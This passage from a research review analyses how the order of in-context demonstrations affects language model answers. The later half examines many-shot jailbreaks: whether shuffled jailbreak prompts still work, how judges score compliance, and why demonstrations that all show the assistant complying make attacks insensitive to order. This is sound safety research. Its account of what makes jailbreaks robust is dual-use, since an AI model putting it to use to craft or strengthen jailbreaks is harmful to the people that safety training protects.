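For any weights and evidence, the variance of the pull over random orders is

$$\operatorname{Var}(P) = \frac{1}{n-1}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i-\bar w)^2\right]\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-\bar e)^2\right]$$

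where $\bar w$ and $\bar e$ are the averages. To see why, write $S_w$ and $S_e$ for the two sums of squares. In a random order, the evidence at any one position has variance $S_e/n$. Any two positions have covariance $-S_e/(n(n-1))$, which is negative because a demonstration used in one place is no longer available for the other. Adding these terms with their weights gives $S_w S_e/(n-1)$.

In the example, the weights differ from their average of 0.25 by −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, so $S_w$ is 0.05. The evidence averages zero, so $S_e$ is 4. The variance is 0.05 × 4 / 3 ≈ 0.067, and the standard deviation is 0.26.

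The ideal learner weights all demonstrations equally, so $S_w$ is zero and order makes no difference. The variance is also zero if every demonstration supplies the same evidence, whatever the weights.

The weights in the example rise more steeply than those of real readers: the last is four times the first, while Gao and Gao measured a ratio of at most about 2.3. If the scores rise evenly by a total of 0.85 nats over the four slots, the weights become 0.16, 0.21, 0.27 and 0.36, and the standard deviation drops to 0.18.

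The model may also explain why brakes can remove a general preference for late demonstrations while the answer to a single prompt still depends on their order. Suppose the brakes cut the last weight from 0.4 to 0.1, the same as the first. The middle two weights are still 0.2 and 0.3, so the standard deviation over orders falls only from 0.26 to 0.19.

Chlon and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for sequences of zeros and ones, in which position encodings replace the weights. A real transformer is more complicated. Because of the causal mask, moving a demonstration can change its evidence as well as its weight. Two demonstrations together may also provide evidence that neither provides alone.

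### Training models to depend less on order

One way to reduce the effect of order without training is to run the prompt in several orders and average the probabilities. This multiplies the compute needed for every answer by the number of orders, so researchers have tried to make the model itself less sensitive to order.

Training on longer prompts alone may not help. Gao and Gao fine-tuned Qwen3-4B for 400 steps on many-shot prompts and trained a second copy on few-shot prompts. They expected the many-shot copy to develop stronger brakes, since recency bias should reduce accuracy more on many-shot prompts. Disabling the brakes afterwards raised the margin by 1.32 nats in the many-shot copy and 1.44 nats in the few-shot copy, so they found no sign that many-shot training had strengthened the brakes.

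*Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* introduces InfoAC, an early method that targets the unequal representations created by the causal mask without changing the mask. A frozen copy of the model supplies each demonstration's representation when it comes last and can draw on all the others. Training then pushes the demonstration's representations at earlier positions towards that one. A second objective makes the model's final representation, just before it chooses an answer, similar across orders. Training doesn't require correct answers to the training questions, and it adjusts only small matrices added to the attention layers.

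With ten demonstrations, InfoAC reduced how often a model that answered an input correctly by majority vote got it wrong under at least one of 20 orders. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, this share fell from 56.6% to 15.9% on five-way sentiment and from 74.9% to 9.5% on deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Majority-vote accuracy on the sentiment task rose only from 50.1% to 51.8%, so most of the benefit was consistency. The training also helped at other prompt lengths, but less with long prompts. With 50 demonstrations, the share fell from 64.3% to 38.5%.

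These tests used new questions from the same datasets as the training, and only tasks with definite answers. InfoAC did less well when Chen and colleagues, in their work on PEARL, trained it on a mixture of tasks and tested it on unseen ones.

PEARL grew out of a workshop paper, *Simple Permutations Can Fool Llama* (2024), in which Chen, Bian and colleagues reported that a search for bad orders could degrade a model's answers with a success rate of nearly 100%. They proposed training against the worst order as a defence. The success rate depends heavily on how large a drop in performance counts as a success.

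Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the model's average error on the orders that happen to occur in the training data. PEARL instead aims to lower the error on the worst order of each example:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\Pi}\; \ell(\theta;\, \Pi p, x, y)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $p$ for the demonstrations, $\Pi$ for a way of reordering them, $x$ and $y$ for the question and its correct answer, and $\ell$ for the error. Trying every order of the demonstrations for every question would take too long, so a second, smaller network learns to propose orders that raise the language model's error. The two networks train in alternation, and the language model learns to answer correctly despite those orders. A penalty discourages the smaller network from blending several demonstrations into one position instead of rearranging them.

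Chen and colleagues first tried this on a small transformer that learns linear functions from examples. With five demonstrations, the average error fell from 1.28 to 0.87 and the error under the worst order fell from 5.03 to 1.33. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 13 language tasks and tested it on four others. The table gives the scores with four demonstrations, on a scale of 0 to 100, where the worst order is the worst of all 24 for each question:

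| Training method | Average over orders | Worst order | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.7 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning with random shuffles | 57.7 | 31.8 | 25.9 |
| InfoAC | 58.6 | 33.0 | 25.6 |
| PEARL | 63.1 | 39.6 | 23.5 |

PEARL raised the worst-order score by nine points, much more than random shuffling did. But the average score also rose, by more than a third of that amount, so the gap between an average order and the worst narrowed by less than six points, and the model's score still depended heavily on order.

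Chen and colleagues discard the small network after training, so answering a question takes no more computation than before. The network had a twentieth as many trainable parameters as the language model, and the whole training run took 246 steps on a single graphics processor. Unlike InfoAC, PEARL needs correct answers for its training examples. Both methods need access to the model's weights, so people using closed commercial models can't apply them.

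Chen and colleagues trained with only five demonstrations but also tested prompts with 8 to 64. The worst-case score was 24% to 40% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The average score rose from 61.8 to 66.5 with 8 demonstrations, but only from 68.1 to 70.4 with 64. No search can cover every order of 64 demonstrations, so the true worst case at that length is unknown.

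## What happens to the order effect as demonstrations multiply

The large order effects reported in 2021 and 2022 came from prompts with only a few demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues used as many as 2,000, with models that accepted up to 80,000 tokens. Their main tests cover five classification datasets with between 6 and 151 labels. Clinic-150, which has the most labels, contains requests to a virtual assistant, such as asking for a meal suggestion, and the model has to name the intent behind each.

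The experiments used 250 target queries per dataset, and the models could output only valid labels. On every dataset, the flip rate averaged over three shuffles was less than half as high with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10.

Part of this fall may have little to do with how strongly order affects the model. Ten demonstrations can show at most ten of the 151 labels, so for most queries the right label is missing and the model has to guess. Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised the accuracy of one Llama-2 model by 36.8 points on average. When the model finds a good match in the prompt, its margin is probably larger, so the same shift in margin changes fewer answers. We can't tell from the flip rate whether shuffles moved the margins less or the margins grew.

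Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, tested larger models, namely Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their main comparisons use 64 demonstrations. For order, they compared a random arrangement with two that depend on how similar each demonstration is to the target query. The table gives average scores on a scale of 0 to 100, with a different measure for each kind of task:

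| Order | Summarization | Translation | Reasoning | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.0 | 55.3 | 65.0 | 53.9 |
| Most similar first | 30.7 | 55.7 | 64.1 | 53.4 |
| Most similar last | 30.9 | 55.2 | 64.8 | 53.9 |

None of the differences is much larger than the variation between repeated runs. These are averages, so many individual answers could have changed without moving them. If late demonstrations counted for much more than early ones, as a strong recency bias would imply, putting the most relevant ones last should have helped, but it made no visible difference.

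In *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with Llama-2 on Bertsch and colleagues' five classification datasets. They drew on pools of about 1,000 demonstrations and reordered them in blocks. Average accuracy was 86.2% in the original order, 86.5% with the most relevant blocks last, and 85.7% with the order reversed.

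### Sorted orders are a different matter

A random shuffle of a long prompt almost always mixes the labels well. Bertsch and colleagues also tested a sorted order, with all demonstrations of the same label next to each other. With 1,169 demonstrations from Clinic-150, sorting lowered a Llama-2 model's accuracy by 25.7 points. The model averaged 84.4% with random orders at that length, so sorting would leave it at about 59%.

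In short prompts, sorting had very little effect. Ten demonstrations drawn from 151 labels rarely share a label, so sorting them is much like shuffling them. With 1,169 demonstrations, each label appears almost eight times on average, and sorting produces an order that a random shuffle would almost never produce.

*Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (2024) reports the same kind of damage in stronger models. The task was to name the relationship between two things in a sentence, with 41 possible answers and three demonstrations of each, 123 in all. Grouping the demonstrations by answer reduced accuracy by 20.3% for GPT-4-turbo and 22.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Baek and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the same model can tolerate one kind of reordering but not another. A small model, ChatGLM3-6B, lost only 3.3%, but it had less accuracy to lose. In the main test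 with three demonstrations per answer, it scored 38.9, compared with 79.5 for GPT-4-turbo.

Bertsch and colleagues suggest that grouping hurts because a model represents a demonstration better when it has recently seen others with different labels. In a grouped prompt, most demonstrations are surrounded only by others with the same label. Xiao and colleagues have some evidence for this explanation. When they formed blocks out of similar demonstrations, accuracy averaged 76.4%, compared with 82.7% for random blocks. Swapping a tenth of the demonstrations between the blocks of similar ones raised accuracy to 81.0%. The test doesn't isolate the effect of order, though, because their system selected whole blocks for each query, so the grouping also affected which demonstrations the model could use.

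The other possible explanation is position. Grouping puts all the examples of one label early and all those of another late, so a preference for late demonstrations favours the later labels. Mistral and InternLM2, two of the models in *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning*, could handle only the labels near the end of a grouped prompt. But the paper describes the decline in GPT-4-turbo and Gemini as unrelated to where a label's examples stood, which fits the first explanation better. Which explanation matters more may well depend on the model.

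### Lookup or cumulative learning?

A long prompt could help a model in two ways. The model might learn cumulatively, using each demonstration to refine what it learned from earlier ones. Or it might mostly look up demonstrations similar to the target query, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain a close match. Order should matter a lot for cumulative learning and much less for lookup, since the target query can attend to a match anywhere in the prompt.

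To test this, Bertsch and colleagues divided 500 demonstrations from Banking-77, a set of customer questions with 77 labels, into blocks of 50 and restricted which blocks could attend to which. The target query could still attend to every block.

| Other blocks that each block can attend to | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All earlier blocks (ordinary attention) | 80.0% |
| The first block and the two before it | 77.5% |
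| The first block and the one before it | 75.1% |
| The first block only | 62.2% |
| The one before it only | 51.2% |
| None | 18.7% |

Accuracy fell only slightly with the first block and two neighbours. The collapse in the last row probably comes from losing the first tokens of the text, not from lost learning. Language models tend to direct surplus attention at those tokens, called an attention sink, and work badly without them. Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on all five datasets with about 1,000 demonstrations. Accuracy averaged 84% with ordinary attention, 82% with the first block and two neighbours, and 9% with isolated blocks.

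Two other results from Bertsch and colleagues point towards lookup. Once blocks held at least ten or so demonstrations, adding more blocks raised accuracy greatly, even though the quality of each block's context stayed about the same. Choosing demonstrations that share words with the query also helped less as prompts grew. On Banking-77, it beat random selection by 51.5 points with one demonstration but by only 4.9 with 1,500, presumably because a random set of 1,500 already contains good matches.

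The restriction on attention was milder than it sounds. With blocks of 50, a demonstration could still attend to as many as 199 others, or 40% of a 500-shot prompt. Information can also travel further over several layers, because each layer gives a block access to information that reached its neighbours in the layer below. The target query can attend to every demonstration, so the model might combine weak evidence from hundreds of them instead of relying on a few good matches. The test is evidence against long-range learning between demonstrations, but not against this kind of pooling.

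Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) ran a test relevant to pooling in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*. They removed either the 10% of demonstrations most similar to the query or the 10% least similar, then divided the score without the least similar by the score without the most similar. If a model relies on close matches, losing them lowers the score more, and the ratio rises above 1. It was well above 1 for most classification tasks and close to 1 for mathematics and summarization. The pattern was the same when they replaced the removed demonstrations with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, so missing labels don't explain it.

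A ratio of 1 is harder to interpret, because a model could score 1 either by drawing on all the demonstrations, which is how Zou and colleagues read it, or by ignoring them all. Still, the evidence for lookup in classification is fairly good, and lookup would explain why random shuffles have so little effect there.

### A hundred demonstrations in the simplified model

The model of position weight times evidence gives a rough idea of how the order effect should change with length. Suppose the weights rise in a straight line and sum to one, so that position i out of n has weight

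$$w_i = \frac{2i}{n(n+1)}$$

With four demonstrations, this gives the earlier weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Half of the demonstrations supply evidence of +1 and half −1. The sum of squared deviations is then $(n-1)/(3n(n+1))$ for the weights and n for the evidence, and the variance formula reduces to

$$\operatorname{Var}(P) = \frac{1}{3(n+1)}$$

The standard deviation therefore falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of demonstrations. A random order spreads both labels more evenly over early and late positions as the number of demonstrations grows.

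When the order is fully sorted, with all the −1s first and all the +1s last, the total pull is $n/(2(n+1))$, which approaches one half as n grows.

| Demonstrations | Standard deviation over random orders | Pull in a fully sorted order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

With four demonstrations, a third of all orders are fully sorted one way or the other, and the pull of a sorted order is only about one and a half standard deviations. With 100, the pull is more than eight standard deviations, and a random shuffle has about a 2 in 10<sup>29</sup> chance of producing a sorted order. So a prompt that is very stable under random shuffles can still be very unstable under a chosen order. Chen and colleagues saw a hint of this in much shorter prompts. When they increased the number of demonstrations from two to six, Llama-3-8B's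 average score generally rose, but its score under the worst order could fall.

A weight that grows a hundredfold from the first demonstration to the last is unrealistic. Gao and Gao measured a ratio of at most about 2.3 in short prompts. If that ratio held for 100 demonstrations, the standard deviation would be about 0.02 and the sorted pull about 0.2. Both are smaller, but the sorted pull is still more than eight times the standard deviation.

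The shape of the weights matters more. If a model put all its weight on the last ten of 100 demonstrations, rising in a straight line within those ten, the standard deviation would be 0.34, higher than with four demonstrations, because a shuffle would determine which labels landed in those ten places. The results also depend on the weights summing to one. If each extra demonstration instead added its own amount to the margin, shuffles would move the margin more in long prompts than in short ones.

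The model also gives every demonstration equal weight, apart from its position. Under lookup, a query from Clinic-150 might draw mainly on the eight or so demonstrations with the right label and a few with confusable labels, so the order effect would shrink more slowly than the total number of demonstrations suggests. The model also leaves out the effects of neighbouring demonstrations, which may be the main reason that grouping hurts. The calculation shows that the contrast between random and sorted orders needs no special mechanism, but it can't predict the size of either effect in a real model.

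### Worked reasoning: an exception?

All the evidence so far comes from demonstrations that give an answer without showing how to reach it. This includes the reasoning tasks of Baek and colleagues, whose prompts contained only questions and answers. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, published in May 2026, studies demonstrations with a worked solution between the question and the answer. One such geometry demonstration can take up about 30 times as many tokens as one from Banking-77, so the experiments stop at 128 demonstrations.

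The reported standard deviation over five random orders grew with the number of demonstrations on competition mathematics and on questions about detective novels. This was true for both Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

They then repeated the measurement with a fresh set of demonstrations, and the growth was much less regular. The table gives the standard deviation in percentage points. The last column is for 128 demonstrations in number theory and 90 in geometry.

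| Model and task | Source of the worked solutions | 16 | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | Dataset | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | Dataset | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | A stronger model | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 2.01 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | The model itself | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | Dataset | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
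| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | Dataset | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | The model itself | 0.72 | 1.13 | 1.62 | 1.16 |

The standard deviation of accuracy across orders grows steadily with more demonstrations for Qwen2.5-14B, but not for Qwen3-14B. Five orders also give only a rough estimate. If the true standard deviation were 1 point and accuracies followed a bell curve, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.35 and 1.67. So Qwen2.5-14B's rise from 0.83 to 1.58 isn't strong evidence on its own, though the increase at every step makes it more convincing.

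The source of the solutions seems to matter at least as much as their number. Llama's accuracy varied widely between orders with solutions from the dataset, but far less with solutions it had written itself, which were selected because their final answers were wrong. Its average accuracy was also higher with its own solutions. For Qwen3-8B, the spread in accuracy between orders grew with a stronger model's solutions and shrank with Qwen's own. Order seems to matter most when the demonstrations are hard for a model to follow, rather than whenever they contain reasoning.

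Even where the spread grew, it mostly stayed small. Apart from Llama with the dataset's solutions, the largest spread in the table is about 2 points, the same as the average Li and colleagues found for prompts with 8 to 28 demonstrations. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ.

### Why reasoning might depend more on order

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* explains the growth as a kind of learning in which the model picks up a procedure from the demonstrations, and some sequences teach it better than others. One piece of evidence comes from comparing demonstrations by their similarity to the query. On Banking-77, the most similar ones did better than the least similar, as lookup predicts. But on the reasoning tasks, where two geometry problems, for example, can look alike and need different methods, the most similar demonstrations did worse than dissimilar or unselected ones.

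The researchers also replaced every worked solution in a geometry prompt with the solution to the first problem, but kept the questions and final answers. With 16 demonstrations, this made little or no difference. With 128, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 73.1% to 70.6% for Qwen3-14B. This suggests that the models used the solutions, but the drops are not much larger than the differences between random orders in the table above.

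If sequence matters, a planned order should beat an arbitrary one. The researchers' method treats the prompt as a path:

1. Use a separate model to turn each demonstration, including its solution, into a list of numbers, so that similar demonstrations lie close together.
2. Measure the angle $\theta_i$ by which the path turns at each demonstration. If $s_i$ is the step from demonstration i to the next, found by subtracting the first list of numbers from the second, then:

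$$\cos\theta_i = \frac{s_{i-1}\cdot s_i}{\lVert s_{i-1}\rVert\,\lVert s_i\rVert}$$

3. Search for an order with short steps and few sharp turns.

The largest gain was 5.42 points, from 75.37% to 80.79% accuracy, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 demonstrations. The gain was 5.2 points with 16 demonstrations and only 0.2 with 128. When a different model produced the numbers in step 1, the gain with 64 demonstrations shrank to 1.5 points.

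They also built jagged orders, which keep similar demonstrations close together but turn sharply. Smooth orders beat jagged ones in all sixteen comparisons, covering two models, two mathematics tasks and four prompt lengths. But their average advantage tended to shrink as prompts got longer, from 4.1 points with 16 demonstrations to 1.8 with 128, while the spread over random orders tended to grow. The paper makes a good case that order still matters for worked reasoning in long prompts, but a weaker case that it matters more as demonstrations multiply.

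### What to compare a long jailbreak with

The 39-point swing in four-shot sentiment classification is a poor guide to how much order matters in a jailbreak with dozens or hundreds of demonstrations. Even in ordinary classification, most of the sensitivity to random shuffling can disappear at that length. A long jailbreak that still works after a shuffle may therefore be no more robust to reordering than a long harmless prompt.

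A fair comparison for a many-shot jailbreak is a harmless prompt with as many demonstrations and answers of similar length, which neither kind of experiment above quite provides. Classification demonstrations end in a label of a few words, much shorter than the full responses in a jailbreak. Worked solutions are closer in length, but they show a method that the model must apply correctly, whereas a jailbreak only has to make the model comply.

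## What was found when many-shot jailbreaks were shuffled

The most direct evidence on shuffled jailbreaks comes from a short appendix to *PANDAS*, which used two open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. The researchers randomly collected 30 many-shot prompts that had succeeded, meaning that a judge model rated the answer unsafe and the answer contained none of a fixed list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". They then shuffled the demonstrations in each prompt and scored the new answers the same way.

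Most of the prompts still worked after the shuffle. Prompts that had failed both tests before it also failed afterward. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, but they also describe many-shot jailbreaks as nearly permutation-invariant, meaning that reordering the demonstrations makes almost no difference. They give too few details to support that description.

The appendix does not report:

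- how many of the 30 prompts still worked, so "most" could mean 16 or 29;
- whether there were 30 prompts for each model or 30 in total;
- how many times the researchers shuffled each prompt;
- how many demonstrations the prompts contained;
- how many failed prompts they reshuffled;
- how often a successful prompt works again in its original order.

The number of shuffles matters because a prompt that still works after one shuffle may fail after others. So does the number of demonstrations, since the paper's main experiments use 8 to 128, and ordinary classification is more sensitive to order near the low end of that range.

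It's also unclear how many attempts each shuffled prompt got. In the main experiments, each target query gets three attempts and counts as a success if any of them works. If the shuffle test used the same rule, a prompt that worked only half the time would still pass with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, so the test could miss a large loss of reliability.

### What thirty prompts can show

Suppose that all 30 prompts had survived. If shuffling really breaks a share f of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 is

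$$(1-f)^{30}$$

The chance of a perfect score would be 21% if the true failure rate f were 5%, and 4% if f were 10%. By the usual convention of ruling out only those rates that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time, f could be as high as 9.5% even after a perfect score.

For other counts, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible survival rates. It works better in small samples than the simpler textbook formula:

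$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of prompts that survived, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The counts in the table are hypothetical because the real count is unknown.

| Prompts that still work, out of 30 | Share | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
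| 30 | 100% | 89% to 100% |
| 28 | 93% | 79% to 98% |
| 25 | 83% | 66% to 93% |
| 20 | 67% | 49% to 81% |
| 16 | 53% | 36% to 70% |

The researchers are unlikely to have described the results as nearly invariant if only 16 prompts had survived, so the real count was probably near the top of the table. But even if 25 survived, shuffling could still break a third of successful prompts in general. If there were 30 prompts for each model and 50 of the 60 survived, the interval for the survival rate would still run from 72% to 91%.

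These intervals also assume that the prompts are independent. If several shared demonstrations or had similar target queries, the effective sample size would be smaller than 30.

### The missing rerun

Some prompts would probably have failed on a second run even without a shuffle. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this kind of noise on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models in the shuffle test. The model received 876 harmful requests directly, without demonstrations, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Over five runs, the label changed at least once for 5.1% of requests under greedy decoding and 23.6% at temperature 1, a common setting for random sampling.

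The noise in the shuffle test could have been lower or higher than Larsen measured. It could have been lower because Larsen counted changes between refusal and partial compliance, which a pass/fail score might ignore, and counted any change over five runs, while the shuffle test may have compared only two. It could have been higher because the prompts in the shuffle test had all drawn compliance at least once, while most of Larsen's direct requests drew steady refusals, and the labels were less stable for requests that the model complied with more often.

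Collecting only successful prompts adds another problem, because some of them will have succeeded by luck. A prompt that works 70% of the time has a good chance of getting into the collection, but a 30% chance of failing on the next run in any order. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which 50 harmful requests were sent to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. The model judge found no successes with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request it found at least one success for half of the requests.

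This noise would make jailbreaks look more sensitive to order than they are, since some of the prompts that failed after the shuffle would also have failed if rerun in the original order. So the missing rerun doesn't undermine the finding that most prompts survived, but it does mean we can't tell how many of the failures, if there were any, the new order caused.

Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, show how to run the control. They tested 18 models that accept both images and text, including Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5, on ordinary questions. They reordered answer options, passages of text or images, and counted a question as flipped if its answer changed under any of six orders. For two Gemini models, they also ran one order six times and subtracted the flips they saw there:

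$$\Delta_{\text{order}} = \text{flip rate over six orders} - \text{flip rate over six identical runs}$$

| Task and model | Six identical runs | Six orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images, Gemini Pro 3.1 | 3% | 10% | 7 points |
| Medical images, Gemini Flash 3 | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Medical text, Gemini Pro 3.1 | 11% | 20% | 9 points |
| Medical text, Gemini Flash 3 | 15% | 21% | 6 points |

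These runs used temperature 0, which should make a model nearly deterministic, but Gemini Flash 3's responses still flipped about 70% as often with identical prompts as with reordered ones.

Thirty prompts would be a small sample even with this control. Suppose five prompts failed after a shuffle and none failed in a rerun. If shuffles and reruns were equally likely to break a prompt, all five failures would come from shuffles, or all five from reruns, one time in 16. That is about 6%, which is suggestive but doesn't meet the usual 5% standard.

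### What the persistent failures suggest

The failed prompts help show what would have happened if order had decided the outcome. On AdvBench, a standard collection of 520 harmful requests, the judge in *PANDAS* counted ordinary many-shot jailbreaks with 64 demonstrations as successful on 45% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B. If order alone determined which prompts worked, about 45% of the successful prompts and about 45% of the failed ones would work after a shuffle.

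The failed prompts still failed after their demonstrations were shuffled. Shuffling changes neither the target query nor which demonstrations are included, so most outcomes probably depend on those. The number of failed prompts is unknown, which makes this conclusion less certain. If each prompt had a 45% chance of success, three prompts would all fail 17% of the time, so three failures would be weak evidence, but 30 would be hard to explain by chance.

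The test can't show whether the target query or the set of demonstrations matters more. An experimenter could find out by replacing each in turn while keeping the other fixed.

There is some reason to suspect the query. HarmBench, the other main collection in the paper, includes many requests that the models answer without any jailbreak. The table gives the judge's success rates:

| Model and collection | No demonstrations | 64 demonstrations |
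|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| GLM-4-9B, AdvBench | 1.4% | 36.2% |
| GLM-4-9B, HarmBench | 45.0% | 68.8% |

About a quarter of HarmBench's requests concern copyright, and most models comply with those. As many as 60% of Llama's successes on HarmBench, and 65% of GLM's, could therefore be on requests that the model would have answered without the demonstrations. Shuffling the demonstrations could hardly make those prompts fail. The appendix doesn't identify which dataset the 30 prompts came from. This problem could account for much of the result if they came from HarmBench, but it almost disappears if they came from AdvBench.

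The selection also left out prompts that passed one test and failed the other. With eight demonstrations on AdvBench, GLM-4-9B's success rate was 34% according to the judge and 25% according to the refusal-phrase check, so the two disagreed on at least 9% of requests. These mixed cases are probably closer to the line between refusal and compliance, so leaving them out will tend to make the results look more stable than they would across all prompts.

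### How much depends on the scoring

The two kinds of test can give very different results. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight jailbreak methods on three open models. For one method, a refusal-phrase check gave an average success rate of 96.0%, while a judge model that also considered how specific and convincing the answer was gave 2.7%. They reviewed 50 of the responses and found that 31 only restated the request, with neither a refusal phrase nor an answer.

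The problem was much smaller for the method closest to a many-shot jailbreak, which used 20 harmful demonstrations. The refusal-phrase check gave success rates of 0%, 40% and 2% on the three models, and the judge gave 0%, 44% and 2%. The shuffle experiment also required a prompt to pass both tests, which protects against counting an irrelevant answer as a success.

Judge models can still disagree, especially about compliance. Larsen had two judges label about 35,000 responses, and they agreed on 89.1%, but most of these were refusals. Of the 2,915 responses that one judge labelled as full compliance, the other gave the same label to only 1,417, or 49%. A different judge might therefore have selected a different 30 prompts, and a borderline answer's label could change after a shuffle even if its content barely changed.

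### Studies that averaged over order

Other work on many-shot jailbreaks averages over demonstration order. Anil and colleagues randomized the order of their demonstrations and fitted a power law relating the attack's effectiveness to the number of demonstrations alone. The power law fit well, so average effectiveness can be predicted without knowing the order, but individual prompts could still vary widely around that average.

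In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) averaged each result over five random orders and showed the variation as error bars. They found that safety weakened mainly as the context got longer, even when the demonstrations were identical or harmless, although other parts of their prompts also encouraged compliance. Identical demonstrations have only one order, so order can't explain the effect in that case.

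These error bars probably show order effects better than the 30 prompts do, because the models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the sampling noise. But they describe the success rate over 50 target queries, so answers that changed in opposite directions can cancel out.

### Newer models

Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B are small and now two years old. A search found no similar shuffle test on any model released in 2026, though it did not cover the safety documents that developers publish with their models.

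The closest experiment found is in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026), which tested models including Gemma 4 31B, a Google model from 2026. The prompts contained 64 demonstrations of an assistant complying, half with harmful requests and half with harmless ones. Dai and Patel arranged the two kinds in five ways, one of them random, and measured how often the model complied with a new harmful request.

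| Model | Spread in compliance between arrangements |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 35 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 19 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | about 13 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | little change |

Each arrangement had 2,808 trials, so chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B refused most requests in every arrangement, so order could make little difference.

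Llama-3.1-8B was used in both experiments. Its jailbreaks mostly survived the random shuffle, but its compliance rate moved by about 19 points when Dai and Patel rearranged the demonstrations, so order can affect this model. Some of the difference may come from the arrangements, since several of Dai and Patel's grouped the demonstrations by kind, unlike a random shuffle. But their prompts also contained two kinds of demonstration, while those in the shuffle test contained only harmful ones.

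## Repetition as an explanation: every demonstration carries the same message

Most of the jailbreaks in the shuffle test may have survived because every demonstration showed the assistant complying. Swapping two demonstrations only replaces one example of compliance with another, whereas a swap in a sentiment prompt can change which label is nearest the target query.

The arithmetic of attention fits this explanation. Suppose an attention head gives demonstration i a weight $a_i$ and copies information $v_i$ from it. The head's output is the sum of $a_i v_i$ over all the demonstrations. If every demonstration holds the same information v, then

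$$\sum_i a_i v_i = v\sum_i a_i$$

and only the total attention matters, not how the head divides it. A head could strongly prefer late demonstrations and still produce the same output after a shuffle. In two-label tasks, Gao and Gao found that each reader spends a roughly fixed total on the matching label tokens, so extra ones only divide it further.

Real demonstrations are never this uniform, since each has its own request and answer. Whether the explanation works depends on how much demonstrations can differ before order starts to matter.

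### How similar the demonstrations need to be

In the simplified model of position weight times evidence, weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and two demonstrations on each side gave a standard deviation of 0.26 over random orders. Now suppose that all four demonstrations favour compliance, with evidence of 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0. The squared deviations from the average add up to 0.02 instead of 4, so the variance formula gives

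$$\operatorname{Var}(P) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.02}{3} \approx 0.00033$$

and the standard deviation falls to about 0.02. The table adds two more cases with the same weights.

| Evidence from the four demonstrations | Average pull | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0.26 | −0.4 and 0.4 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.97 and 1.03 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
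| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.52 and 1.48 |

The standard deviation is zero when all demonstrations carry equal evidence, whatever the weights, and it stays small when the evidence is nearly equal, even if the weights are extreme. For example, if the model used only the last demonstration, the standard deviation would be 0.07 for the nearly equal prompt and 1 for the mixed one.

In the bottom row, all four demonstrations favour compliance, but order still matters because one supplies most of the evidence. Its position therefore matters more than the order of the labels in the mixed prompt. Something like this could happen in a jailbreak if the model relied mainly on the demonstration most similar to the target query, as it seems to do in classification.

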